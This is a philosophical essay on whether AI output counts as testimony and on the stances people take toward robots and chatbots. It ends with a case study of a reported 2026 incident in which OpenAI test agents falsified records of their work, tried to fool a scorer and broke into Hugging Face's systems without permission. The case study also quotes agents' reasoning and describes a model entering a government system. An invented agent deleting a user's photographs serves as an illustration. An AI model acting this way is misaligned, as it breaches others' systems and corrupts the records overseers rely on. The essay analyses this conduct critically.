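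*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that we already treat AI output as testimony. People trust these systems more on some subjects than on others and consider their track record. According to the paper, this is judging a speaker's credibility rather than just reading data. It concludes that we therefore need a principled reason to dismiss everything the systems say about their own inner states.

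The first step is weak, because people make the same adjustments for instruments. A cook may rely on a thermometer for roast beef but not for boiling sugar, because it is inaccurate at high temperatures. The demand for a principled reason is fair, and the charity has one. It can check the system's answers about deposits against the law, but nobody can check "I am not conscious" in that way. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI*, also traced where such denials come from. They were almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers use in post-training. A denial that a model learned from example dialogues is poor evidence about its inner states, and so is an admission that a user coaxed out of it.

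Some philosophers argue that AI systems can make assertions because people gain knowledge from what a computer tells them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses this argument and claims that only something capable of being a cooperative speaker can make an assertion. The argument from knowledge seems inadequate, since people also gain knowledge from tree rings, which don't assert anything.

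A more modest proposal is that a language model's output inherits some of the value of other people's testimony. Thousands of tenants and lawyers have written about deposits and corrected one another, and a model trained on their texts may benefit from those corrections. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts this only where the corrections survive training, and denies that it makes the model a speaker who takes responsibility. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than it preserves sources or the facts that would overturn a claim. If so, a model could easily learn the usual rule about deposits and miss the exception for a lodger who paid in repairs. Even a user who regards the whole conversation as make-believe would need to know about this risk before acting on the answer.

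### Answers without judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that lower error rates would not solve the main problem. They compare human judgement with text generation at seven stages and find a divide at each. Humans start from perception and social life and parse situations, whereas models start from text and split it into pieces. They think language models also lack the other five things humans have: lived experience, motives, an understanding of causes, a sense of their own uncertainty, and values that give them a stake in being right.

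Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns several documents for users to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single finished answer. The researchers hold that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate.

Part of their case rests on claims about what goes on inside a model, and some of these claims are too sweeping. For example, they write that language models operate on regularities in text, not on representations of the world. The Othello network shows that learning from sequences doesn't rule out such representations, though it doesn't show that a chatbot represents tenancy law.

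They also say that models lack any sense of their own uncertainty and must always produce an output, so "I'm not sure" is only a string of words. But those words can be useful, whether or not the model has such a sense, if they appear mostly with wrong answers. The charity could use its 200 questions to check whether they do.

The claim that Epistemia persists when answers are accurate seems too broad, because it would also apply to a traveller who looks up a train in a timetable. She hasn't evaluated anything either, yet she knows when the train leaves. One could reply that the railway company evaluated the times before publishing them. That is a good reply, but it changes the question to whether somebody has checked the answer, and users needn't do all the checking themselves.

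Their warning about confidence is more convincing. They cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In later research, people believed a very confident eyewitness over a cautious one who described the same accident, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. These studies were about human witnesses, but the model in the example sounds confident every time, and many tenants ask only one question, so they never get enough experience to discount its confidence.

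The charity could measure the effect by recording how often clients follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose that on the unusual questions they follow 54 of the 60 right answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. That is 90 per cent of each, so their reliance doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Their reliance would improve if they followed fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right ones. A warning that made them follow half of each would protect some clients from errors but deprive others of good advice.

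### Guarantees from companies and professionals

The model's developer could offer its own guarantee by promising £500 to anyone who receives a wrong answer about tenancy law. The lodger would then be insured against a wrong answer, but the chance of a right one would still be 60 per cent.

The guarantee could still affect reliability indirectly. At the error rates in the charity's test, the developer would pay out £2,500 for every hundred routine questions and £20,000 for every hundred unusual ones, so it would have a strong reason to improve the model's answers to unusual questions or to exclude such questions from the guarantee. An exclusion would also help the lodger, because she would learn from it that the model often gets her kind of question wrong. Being answerable makes a human speaker more careful in roughly the same way, but the developer would be answering for the model's error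 rate rather than for what the lodger was told about her deposit.

A professional can do more. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* notes that review and correction may become possible when a person or institution takes up a model's output. If one of the charity's lawyers reads the answer, looks up the law and tells the lodger that she will get her deposit back, the lodger has an assurance in Moran's full sense. But that assurance comes from the lawyer, and its value depends on how well she checks the answer. Suppose that, of the hundred unusual answers, she passes all 60 right ones and catches 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Clients then receive 70 answers, of which 60, or about 86 per cent, are right. If she passes on all hundred unchecked, clients can still complain to her afterwards, but only 60 per cent of the answers will be right.

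## How people treat machines, and stances between tool and person

A tenant may thank a chatbot for explaining the rules on deposits and then close the window before it can reply. Which stance suits such a system is a philosophical question, but psychologists can study which stances people actually take, and much of their work so far has been on robots.

### Explaining what a robot did

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) turns Dennett's distinction into a questionnaire called InStance. It contains 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Each story comes with two explanations, one mechanical and one that mentions the robot's mind. In one story, the explanations are that iCub lost its balance for a moment and that it was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards. People move a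 slider towards the explanation they find more plausible, which gives a score from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

The 106 Italian-speaking participants had an average score of 40.73, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Their answers varied a lot by story, with averages from about 10 to 78. Marchesi and colleagues point out that the overall average was well above zero, but this shows little, because it could only have been zero if everybody had chosen the fully mechanical explanation every time. The distribution of the answers is more informative. Among the 89 people with no experience of robots, the answers bunched towards the two ends of the slider. They seem to have picked one kind of explanation for each story, as Dennett would expect of people who use whichever stance works.

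The slider may exaggerate this, because it puts the two explanations at opposite ends. Perhaps iCub lost its balance *because* it was trying to see the cards, but anyone who thinks so can only leave the slider near the middle. The questionnaire also has no human version to compare the scores with. When the researchers tried to make one, participants found it very strange to explain a person's movements by motor calibration.

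Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. The average score was about 51 when iCub was with people and 31 when it was alone. In a second group of 135 people, the scores were 49 and 28. Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complex, so people simplify them by thinking about goals. People who enjoy hard thinking were slightly more likely to choose the mental explanations, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the mechanical ones because these take more effort to work out. This result doesn't fit the idea that people take the intentional stance towards robots out of laziness.

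A robot's behaviour can also change how people explain it. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, describe an experiment in which people watched films with the robot iCub. With some people, it laughed at funny scenes and acted worried at frightening ones, while with others it only beeped. InStance scores rose among people who watched with the expressive robot and didn't change among the others. Laboratories in Genoa and Singapore both found this pattern. But the expressive robot also greeted people and made eye contact, with help from a hidden experimenter, so we can't tell which of its behaviours raised the scores.

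### A joke or a mistake

Suppose you write, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and get the reply, "You ate so healthily!" You will probably take it as a joke if it comes from a friend, but if it comes from a machine, you may wonder whether the machine understood you.

Rao, Wu and Cai, in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested this on 59 Mandarin speakers. They told 30 that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had, though both groups read the same scripted replies. Each participant read 40 replies that clashed with what the other speaker had just said and 40 that fitted it. Afterwards, the participants classified the clashing replies.

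| | Replies attributed to a person | Replies attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as irony | 842 | 634 |
| Classified as a misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Classified as politeness | 102 | 40 |
| P200 effect (microvolts) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| P600 effect (microvolts) | 0.62 | 0.35 |

People who thought they were reading an AI's words took about 55 per cent of the clashing replies as irony, compared with 70 per cent in the other group. They saw a misunderstanding in about 39 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent in the other group.

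The last two rows of the table come from electrodes on the participants' scalps, which recorded tiny changes in voltage as the participants read the key word ("healthily"). The P200 is a positive change about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, and researchers associate it with noticing that something doesn't fit. The P600 begins after about 500 milliseconds. In studies of irony, researchers associate it with the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one. The table shows how much larger each response was for ironic replies than for literal ones. Both differences were smaller when people thought an AI had written the replies. The difference in the P300, a response between these two that researchers link to surprise, was about the same in both groups, so the AI group doesn't seem to have been paying less attention.

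Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a partial intentional stance towards AI, but the classifications support a narrower conclusion. Someone who says the AI misunderstood still credits it with a belief, here the false belief that the speaker had eaten well. Calling the AI ironic means crediting it with a more complex intention, because an ironic speaker wants the listener to recognise that she doesn't mean what she says. So participants may have taken the intentional stance equally often in both groups, but ascribed simpler states to the AI.

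The P600 results are hard to interpret too. Rao and colleagues think the effect was smaller for the AI because people put less effort into looking for its intentions. But within the AI group, the effect was also smaller in people who considered AI more trustworthy, which the researchers attribute to trust making irony easier to understand. Both explanations may be right, but a smaller effect could then mean either that someone made less effort or that they understood easily. Rao and colleagues also mention that some replies may have sounded unnatural, and that participants may have blamed an AI for this more readily than they would have blamed a person.

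### Believing that a chatbot is conscious

Researchers studying chatbots have mostly asked people directly what they believe. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than people in southern Europe. In another study the paper describes, about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero chance of having conscious experiences. That figure includes anyone who put the chance at one in a hundred, so it does not show that most participants thought ChatGPT was conscious.

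Shevlin distinguishes ironic from unironic ascriptions of mental states. A reader who says that Hamlet is angry with his uncle doesn't mean it literally, as she would if she said it of her boss. Survey answers about AI may fall in between, because some users aren't sure how seriously they mean them. Ignorance alone doesn't seem to explain the belief that AI systems have experiences, since *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a finding that Americans who knew AI systems better were more likely to ascribe experience to them.

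People can also think a system is intelligent without thinking it is conscious. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributing experience to a system from attributing intelligence to it, and note that the public's attributions often differ from expert opinion. Surveys like the one Shevlin reports are therefore a poor guide to how much people rely on a chatbot's answers.

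None of this research settles what chatbots or robots are. *AI models as consciousness attributors* explains that the cues that affect whether people judge a system conscious may differ from whatever would make it conscious. In an earlier survey it describes, self-reflection and expressions of emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make people judge chatbots conscious. The same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely.

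In the irony experiment, the two groups read identical sentences, so the differences between them can only have come from what they believed about the source. Some differences exist before people meet the machine. *Intentional or Designed?* reports a 2020 study by Bossi and colleagues in which people's resting brain activity predicted whether they would explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions or its design.

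People can find the intentional stance natural for iCub even if it doesn't work in Dennett's sense. On his view, a believer is something the stance works for, and the stance works if it yields good predictions. InStance asks people to explain what iCub has already done, so someone could score 100 and still have no idea what it will do next.

### The butler and the wedding photographs

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of research on artificial agents which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems even though they admit the systems have none. People seem to treat the same machine as an artefact and a social partner at once, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations for how they can do this.

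An invented case is a useful test of these proposals. A woman asks an AI agent to tidy up her laptop and, for fun, tells it to play Mortimer, a butler who can't stand clutter. Mortimer says that nobody needs four thousand pictures of one wedding, and the agent deletes the folder. It was the agent that deleted the files, because Mortimer is a fictional character and can't delete real ones.

**Depictions.** In 2023, the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer proposed that people see social robots as depictions of agents, like puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A child at a puppet show knows that the crocodile is a painted glove, yet shouts at it to leave the sausages alone. She isn't confused, because she is addressing the character that the glove depicts. On this view, someone can talk to a robot's character while knowing that the robot is a machine.

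Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, a commentary on the proposal, argue that Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance can help resolve the puzzle. A stance is a strategy, so a person can take the design stance towards the laptop and the intentional stance towards Mortimer without contradicting herself. Dennett's approach also covers machines that don't depict a character, such as a chess program whose opponent predicts that it will protect its queen. But the two stances alone don't explain why the woman might scold Mortimer, since she could predict him just as well without scolding him. Depiction explains this better, because scolding is how people deal with a butler who misbehaves.

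The two ideas let us predict how she will behave. She may tell Mortimer to bring the pictures back at once while looking for them in the recycle bin herself. The ideas also suggest whom to blame, because audiences don't let a ventriloquist excuse an insult by saying that the dummy said it.

But when a puppet crocodile eats a puppet sausage, no real food is eaten, whereas Mortimer's deletion was part of the scene the agent depicted and also really happened. The ventriloquist also chooses each insult, but nobody chose this deletion. The woman asked for a tidy laptop, and the developers trained a system that can play thousands of characters they have never heard of. The developers may still be responsible for letting it delete files without asking, but only as the makers of a dangerous product, and they would be equally responsible if the agent had played no character.

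**Role play.** Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not settle on one until it has to reveal the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. So it may not have been "thinking of" any particular object while it answered, although it played its part convincingly.

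This view helps predict what the agent will do. A butler who hates clutter is more likely to throw things away than one who is sentimental about weddings, so the woman could have expected trouble from the character she chose. The view also suggests that a second run might spare the photographs. It doesn't excuse the harm. Shanahan and colleagues warn that an agent that is only playing a dangerous character can still do real damage if it has access to tools such as email or a bank account.

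Shevlin objects that comparisons with role play usually assume an agent is playing the role. An actor playing Mortimer would have his own beliefs and wishes, and would stop before destroying somebody's real photographs. Keeling and Street have argued that there is no such agent behind a chatbot. If they are right, the comparison fails on the point that matters most to the woman, because she relied on someone behind Mortimer who knew when to stop.

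Researchers could test part of this by having the agent play Mortimer twice, first in a story about an imaginary laptop and then with access to a real one. If it deleted imaginary photographs freely but asked before deleting real ones, it would be distinguishing between pretending to do something and doing it, whether or not there was anyone behind the character. If it deleted both freely, developers would need another safeguard, such as requiring the user to approve every deletion.

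**Make-believe.** Mallory is more interested in what users are doing. He borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea of a prop, an object whose real features determine what players should imagine. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump hidden in the bushes counts as a bear in the game even before anyone finds it. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's words are props. They have no literal meaning, but they make it true in the game that someone has asked a question or given an answer.

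Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that could play a therapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, began typing to it and asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory replies that if she had really thought DOCTOR was intelligent, she would have believed she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about personal matters and didn't want her boss to watch. People also cry at the theatre without believing anybody has died.

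Make-believe can teach us about the real world. For example, pretending there is a hunter in the sky can help someone find a star. Mallory thinks we learn from calculators in the same way, by treating the marks on the screen as answers to our questions.

On this account, we can expect users to step out of the game when it suits them. Someone may chat politely with a ticket-booking system and then leave mid-sentence once the tickets arrive. The account also implies that users aren't fools for talking to a machine. But it fits some users better than others, and Mallory accepts that some people really are deluded. The people in the survey who said they had believed their chatbot was conscious weren't describing a game, unless they misremembered. Shevlin adds that make-believe is unstable when companies design systems to seem human, because users may slide from pretending into believing.

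The photographs are a different problem, because they are gone even if the woman was pretending all along. Mallory mentions that a banana can stand in for the dagger in a play about Julius Caesar. An agent with access to real files is more like an actor who has been handed a real dagger. The text that deletes a folder may be a prop in the woman's game, but the laptop runs it as a command. Even if the words have no literal meaning, as Mallory holds, the woman needs to know what the program that receives them will do.

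Strasser and Wilby propose an "AI-stance" that treats a system as something between a tool and a person. They think the design stance credits some artificial systems with too little intelligence and the intentional stance credits them with too much. The AI-stance treats a system as fully rational about means but unable to reason about ends. It applies only within the domain the system was made for. A navigation app, for example, finds the quickest way to the airport but does not evaluate whether you should fly. Strasser and Wilby intend the stance for people who are doing something together with a machine, not for someone who reads the log afterwards.

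By taking the AI-stance, the woman could have predicted that the agent would find an efficient way to reduce clutter without stopping to ask whether wedding pictures are clutter. The stance also gives her a way to divide responsibility. Strasser and Wilby suggest that people may deserve a smaller share when they can't foresee what a system will do or are too slow to step in. The woman could hardly have interrupted a command that took a fraction of a second, but she could have copied her files first.

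It is less clear who should bear the rest. Strasser and Wilby propose future research on whether artificial systems could meet their responsibilities through liability insurance. Insurance could compensate the woman, but it wouldn't make the agent responsible, just as insuring a building in case a roof tile hits somebody doesn't make the building responsible for the injury.

The division between means and ends also fails in this case. "Tidy my laptop" doesn't specify what is worth keeping, so the agent had to decide what matters to her. Current assistants also address ends to some degree. They refuse some requests and may ask whether a user really wants to delete something, though one can doubt that this amounts to weighing ends for themselves. It is also hard to say what domain they were made for when one system can tidy folders, write poems and discuss the wedding.

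Strasser and Wilby reject the intentional stance partly because it tempts people to treat machines as moral agents. They acknowledge that Dennett avoids this by reserving moral commitment for a separate personal stance. In his chess example, the player also relies on the computer's rationality only within the game. So the AI-stance may be best understood as a careful way of taking the intentional stance. It adds a reminder that a partner who is very good at finding means may not understand the ends they serve.

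The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational approach to moral status, on which something's moral standing depends on how it appears to us and what part it plays in our lives. Most arguments about moral status first ask whether something has a certain property, such as consciousness, and then ask how to treat it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that people disagree about which property matters, and that nobody can directly observe consciousness in anyone else. People also often decide how to treat something before asking about its properties. A family names its dog and takes it into their home without first settling whether dogs are conscious, and the same family may eat pigs. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that encountering another person's face places us under an obligation before we know what that person is like.

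This approach explains the puzzle by holding that people can treat a machine as a partner without first deciding what it is. It lets us predict that someone who has named a robot and lived with it for years will be reluctant to scrap it, even if an identical new one costs very little. It also draws attention to whether the relationship itself is a good one, which the other proposals mostly ignore. If the woman enjoys spending time with Mortimer, we can ask what that does for her and what the company that provides him gains from it.

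The danger is that something could lose its standing because people treat it badly. Enslaved people were no less equal because slaveholders didn't treat them as equals. A defender could answer that the relationship was unjust and that we can criticise relationships. But the obvious reason to criticise this one is that the enslaved people suffered and had lives of their own to lead. Those are facts about the enslaved people that the slaveholders' attitudes couldn't change.

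A company can design how its machine appears, which could lead people to grant the machine moral standing it lacks. People who watched films alongside the robot iCub saw more of a mind in it when it laughed at the jokes. If appearances were enough for moral standing, the researchers could have changed the robot's moral standing by changing its script.

The relational approach also doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The woman may forgive Mortimer and go on talking to him, and perhaps there is nothing wrong with that. But before she connects the drive that holds her only other copy of the photographs, she should check whether the agent can still delete files without asking her.

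## The 2026 Hugging Face incident seen from each stance

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It took days to find out whose agents they were, and investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other, but they reached both. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the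 attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

### What the logs showed

Reading the logs, the records computers keep of their activity, came closest to taking the physical stance in this case. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could describe how the intruder had moved through its systems, but when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, after comparing details with Hugging Face.

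People can also have the logs and miss the pattern in them. On 4 July, agents in an earlier round of tests caused so much traffic that a shared service at OpenAI broke down. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its incident-response leaders didn't realise at the time that agents were using the service as a message board, or why this mattered. They were a little like Nozick's Martians watching the stockbroker. When Wijk and colleagues studied the board that agents set up on 8 July, they started with about 1.2 million entries. They could count messages only once they had recognised which entries were questions, replies or fragments of files.

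Agents had also falsified some of the records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts show an agent faking the recorded result of something it did. In one, a command that should have produced "REAL" produced "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. Unlike a physicist studying particles, anyone who uses logs to find out what an agent did has to consider what the agent may have wanted the logs to show, which already means taking the intentional stance.

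### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's explanation mostly takes the design stance. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also more often probed systems they weren't supposed to touch as one training run went on.

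The agents then faced tasks that may have had no honest solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

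These findings are useful because they identify things a developer can change. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This result comes from early experiments by the company that sells the product, so it needs independent confirmation. But even a complete account of the training would explain only why so many agents looked for a way round the test, not why hundreds of them dropped other projects on 11 July to attack this particular company.

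### What the agents wanted

METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which "motives" drove the agents and how those motives arose, The Decoder reported. In this case, a false belief explains much of what the agents did. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the approved way. They spent days trying to fool this check, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never installed it.

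An agent with this belief has a good reason to find out how the scorer works. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this seems to have been the main purpose of the attack, since the agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs, or even part of the scorer, on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes a simpler motive, which was to find solutions to steal. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents were looking for answers, and that they may not have considered this cheating.

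To study the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had a language model list every motive it detected in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain access to shared systems | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
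| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get the practice target reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two motives, so the table doesn't show that they wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal solutions. The language model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 and getting solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these judgements carefully, and they warn that an agent might want old records for either purpose.

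The agents' actions are stronger evidence. An agent that wanted only the answer would stop looking once it had it, but these agents kept going even though they could produce the flag. They even warned newcomers not to look at it, because they thought any agent that had seen its flag too early would fail. This makes sense if they believed in a suspicious examiner. They might still have wanted to steal a worked solution, which would also have satisfied the examiner, but many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

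Researchers could help settle the matter by telling half the agents, in an experiment, that nobody will check how they got the flag. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, that half should hand in the flag and stop. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't ask it any questions.

It is also possible that many agents had no real plan. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. The case of Nim, the signing chimpanzee, suggests trying a simpler explanation first, for example that each agent tended to copy the others. This would predict much of their behaviour, but not all of it. One agent dropped an experiment it had planned for the group after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil the agent's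 own result than to help.

Some behaviour that looks heroic also has a simpler explanation. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, but many of them had already seen their flag and expected to fail anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of the evidence about motives comes from what agents wrote to themselves before they acted. Such reasoning can omit what actually produced a decision, as it did in the experiment with hints. In this case the agents were unusually frank, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, perhaps because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read that reasoning.

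This makes the reasoning more credible, just as a private diary is usually more credible than a press release. But people can be wrong about their motives even in a diary, and an agent may not write down everything that influences it. The reasoning is therefore better evidence that an agent had the plans it wrote down than that it had no others. Wijk and colleagues found very little in it about deceiving humans, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that no agent was inclined to deceive them.

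The three investigators also couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, because there were more than a thousand, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one attacker had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as a routine check. The agent that analysed this transcript didn't make it clear that the label was deceptive. A second analysing agent thought the first might even have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

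Both analysing agents could read the label, but they misjudged what it was for and whose approval counted. A human investigator can make the same mistake. Knowing how programmers rely on such labels, and who may approve a change to a company's code, prevents it.

### What makes it an attack

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* calls the event an "accidental cyberattack". Fortune reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both descriptions can be right, because whether a break-in is unauthorised depends on permission, not on a wish to cause damage. Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems, and these specialists may type the same commands as a criminal. When Hugging Face investigated the incident, the safeguards on commercial models similarly couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker,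 so the company analysed its logs with a freely available model on its own computers.

OpenAI correctly describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but here it is judging them by what it wanted from the test. The break-in would have been unauthorised even if OpenAI had wanted it, because only Hugging Face could give permission to enter its systems.

The agents developed their own norms for claiming a job, telling others to wait and vetoing a plan. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent seems to have obeyed. But an agent also seems to have concluded that it was free to explore a different company's cloud service because the board hadn't forbidden it. An observer has to know the board's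 rules to understand that inference, just as Winch's European had to know what the oracle was for. The company that owned the service could still object, because the board had no authority over it.

The agents can't be excused on the ground that they thought the attack was part of the test. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents writing that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that had decided it was allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). This counts against the suggestion in July that the agents may not have seen the attack as cheating. The attack was accidental in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended it, but if the agents had intentions at all, they intended to get into Hugging Face's infrastructure.

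### Asking the agents

One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Most people would reject this reason from a student who cheated in an exam. To hold the agent answerable, someone would have to raise the same objection with it and see whether its behaviour changed.

The agents did make demands of this kind on one another. They apologised for false alarms and pressed each other to keep promises, and one admitted posting under another's name by mistake. In Brandom's terms, they were keeping track of commitments, but only among themselves. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human to what was going on, though between three and six considered it. One reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't its task.

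The agents' runs are over, so nobody can put the objection to them now. If OpenAI restarted the model and showed it one of the transcripts, the new copy would be explaining events it didn't remember. Something similar happened during the incident, when a fault erased part of one agent's history and it found messages it couldn't remember sending. The new copy's explanation might be useful evidence of how the model tends to reason, but the copy couldn't take back what the earlier agent had done, and its promises wouldn't bind later copies.

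The best evidence that such a system can act on a moral reason is that one agent refused to take part. It saw what another agent was doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided to keep away. But refusals were so rare that this one is weak evidence of what another copy would do. If the agents couldn't understand an outsider's demand, they would be exempt from blame on Watson's view, and Hugging Face would have to complain to OpenAI instead.

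### Who answered

OpenAI was answerable for more than the agents' behaviour. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to agents taking the same test. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signals and failed to act on them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though this does not rule out carelessness.

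OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine what had happened, but it set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential material from their report. They state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation is still a weaker test because the company being investigated set its limits.

A separate case led to a public hearing. In June, during an internal test, OpenAI had a model research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a government system without permission, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The system held statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model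 saw patients' records. The company learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he apologised for the breach and for how the company had handled it. "Our response here was not good enough," he told the committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He conceded that it would have been better to give a warning based on partial information.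 The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon gave a reason, accepted that it wasn't good enough and told the committee that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately. The committee can hold the company to this even if Kwon leaves. Whether or not Kwon felt sorry, that is much more than anyone could get from the model. But Australia could demand an answer only because OpenAI had emailed it about the breach, which Kwon agreed might otherwise never have come to light. The government is now considering whether to make such reports compulsory and whether the breach was against the law.

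### What depends on the stance

The dispute over the agents' motives matters for prevention. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, OpenAI might have prevented the attack by telling them how the scorer really worked, though many would then have handed in flags they hadn't earned. If they wanted worked solutions, that explanation would have made less difference. Removing the impossible tasks and no longer rewarding shortcuts should help in either case, so OpenAI can do both without settling the dispute.

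The break-in was unauthorised on either account of the motive, because Hugging Face hadn't given permission. That would be true even if Searle is right and the agents had no real beliefs or desires. OpenAI's duty to warn the Australian government promptly doesn't depend on these questions either, because it arose from what the company knew and what its model had done.

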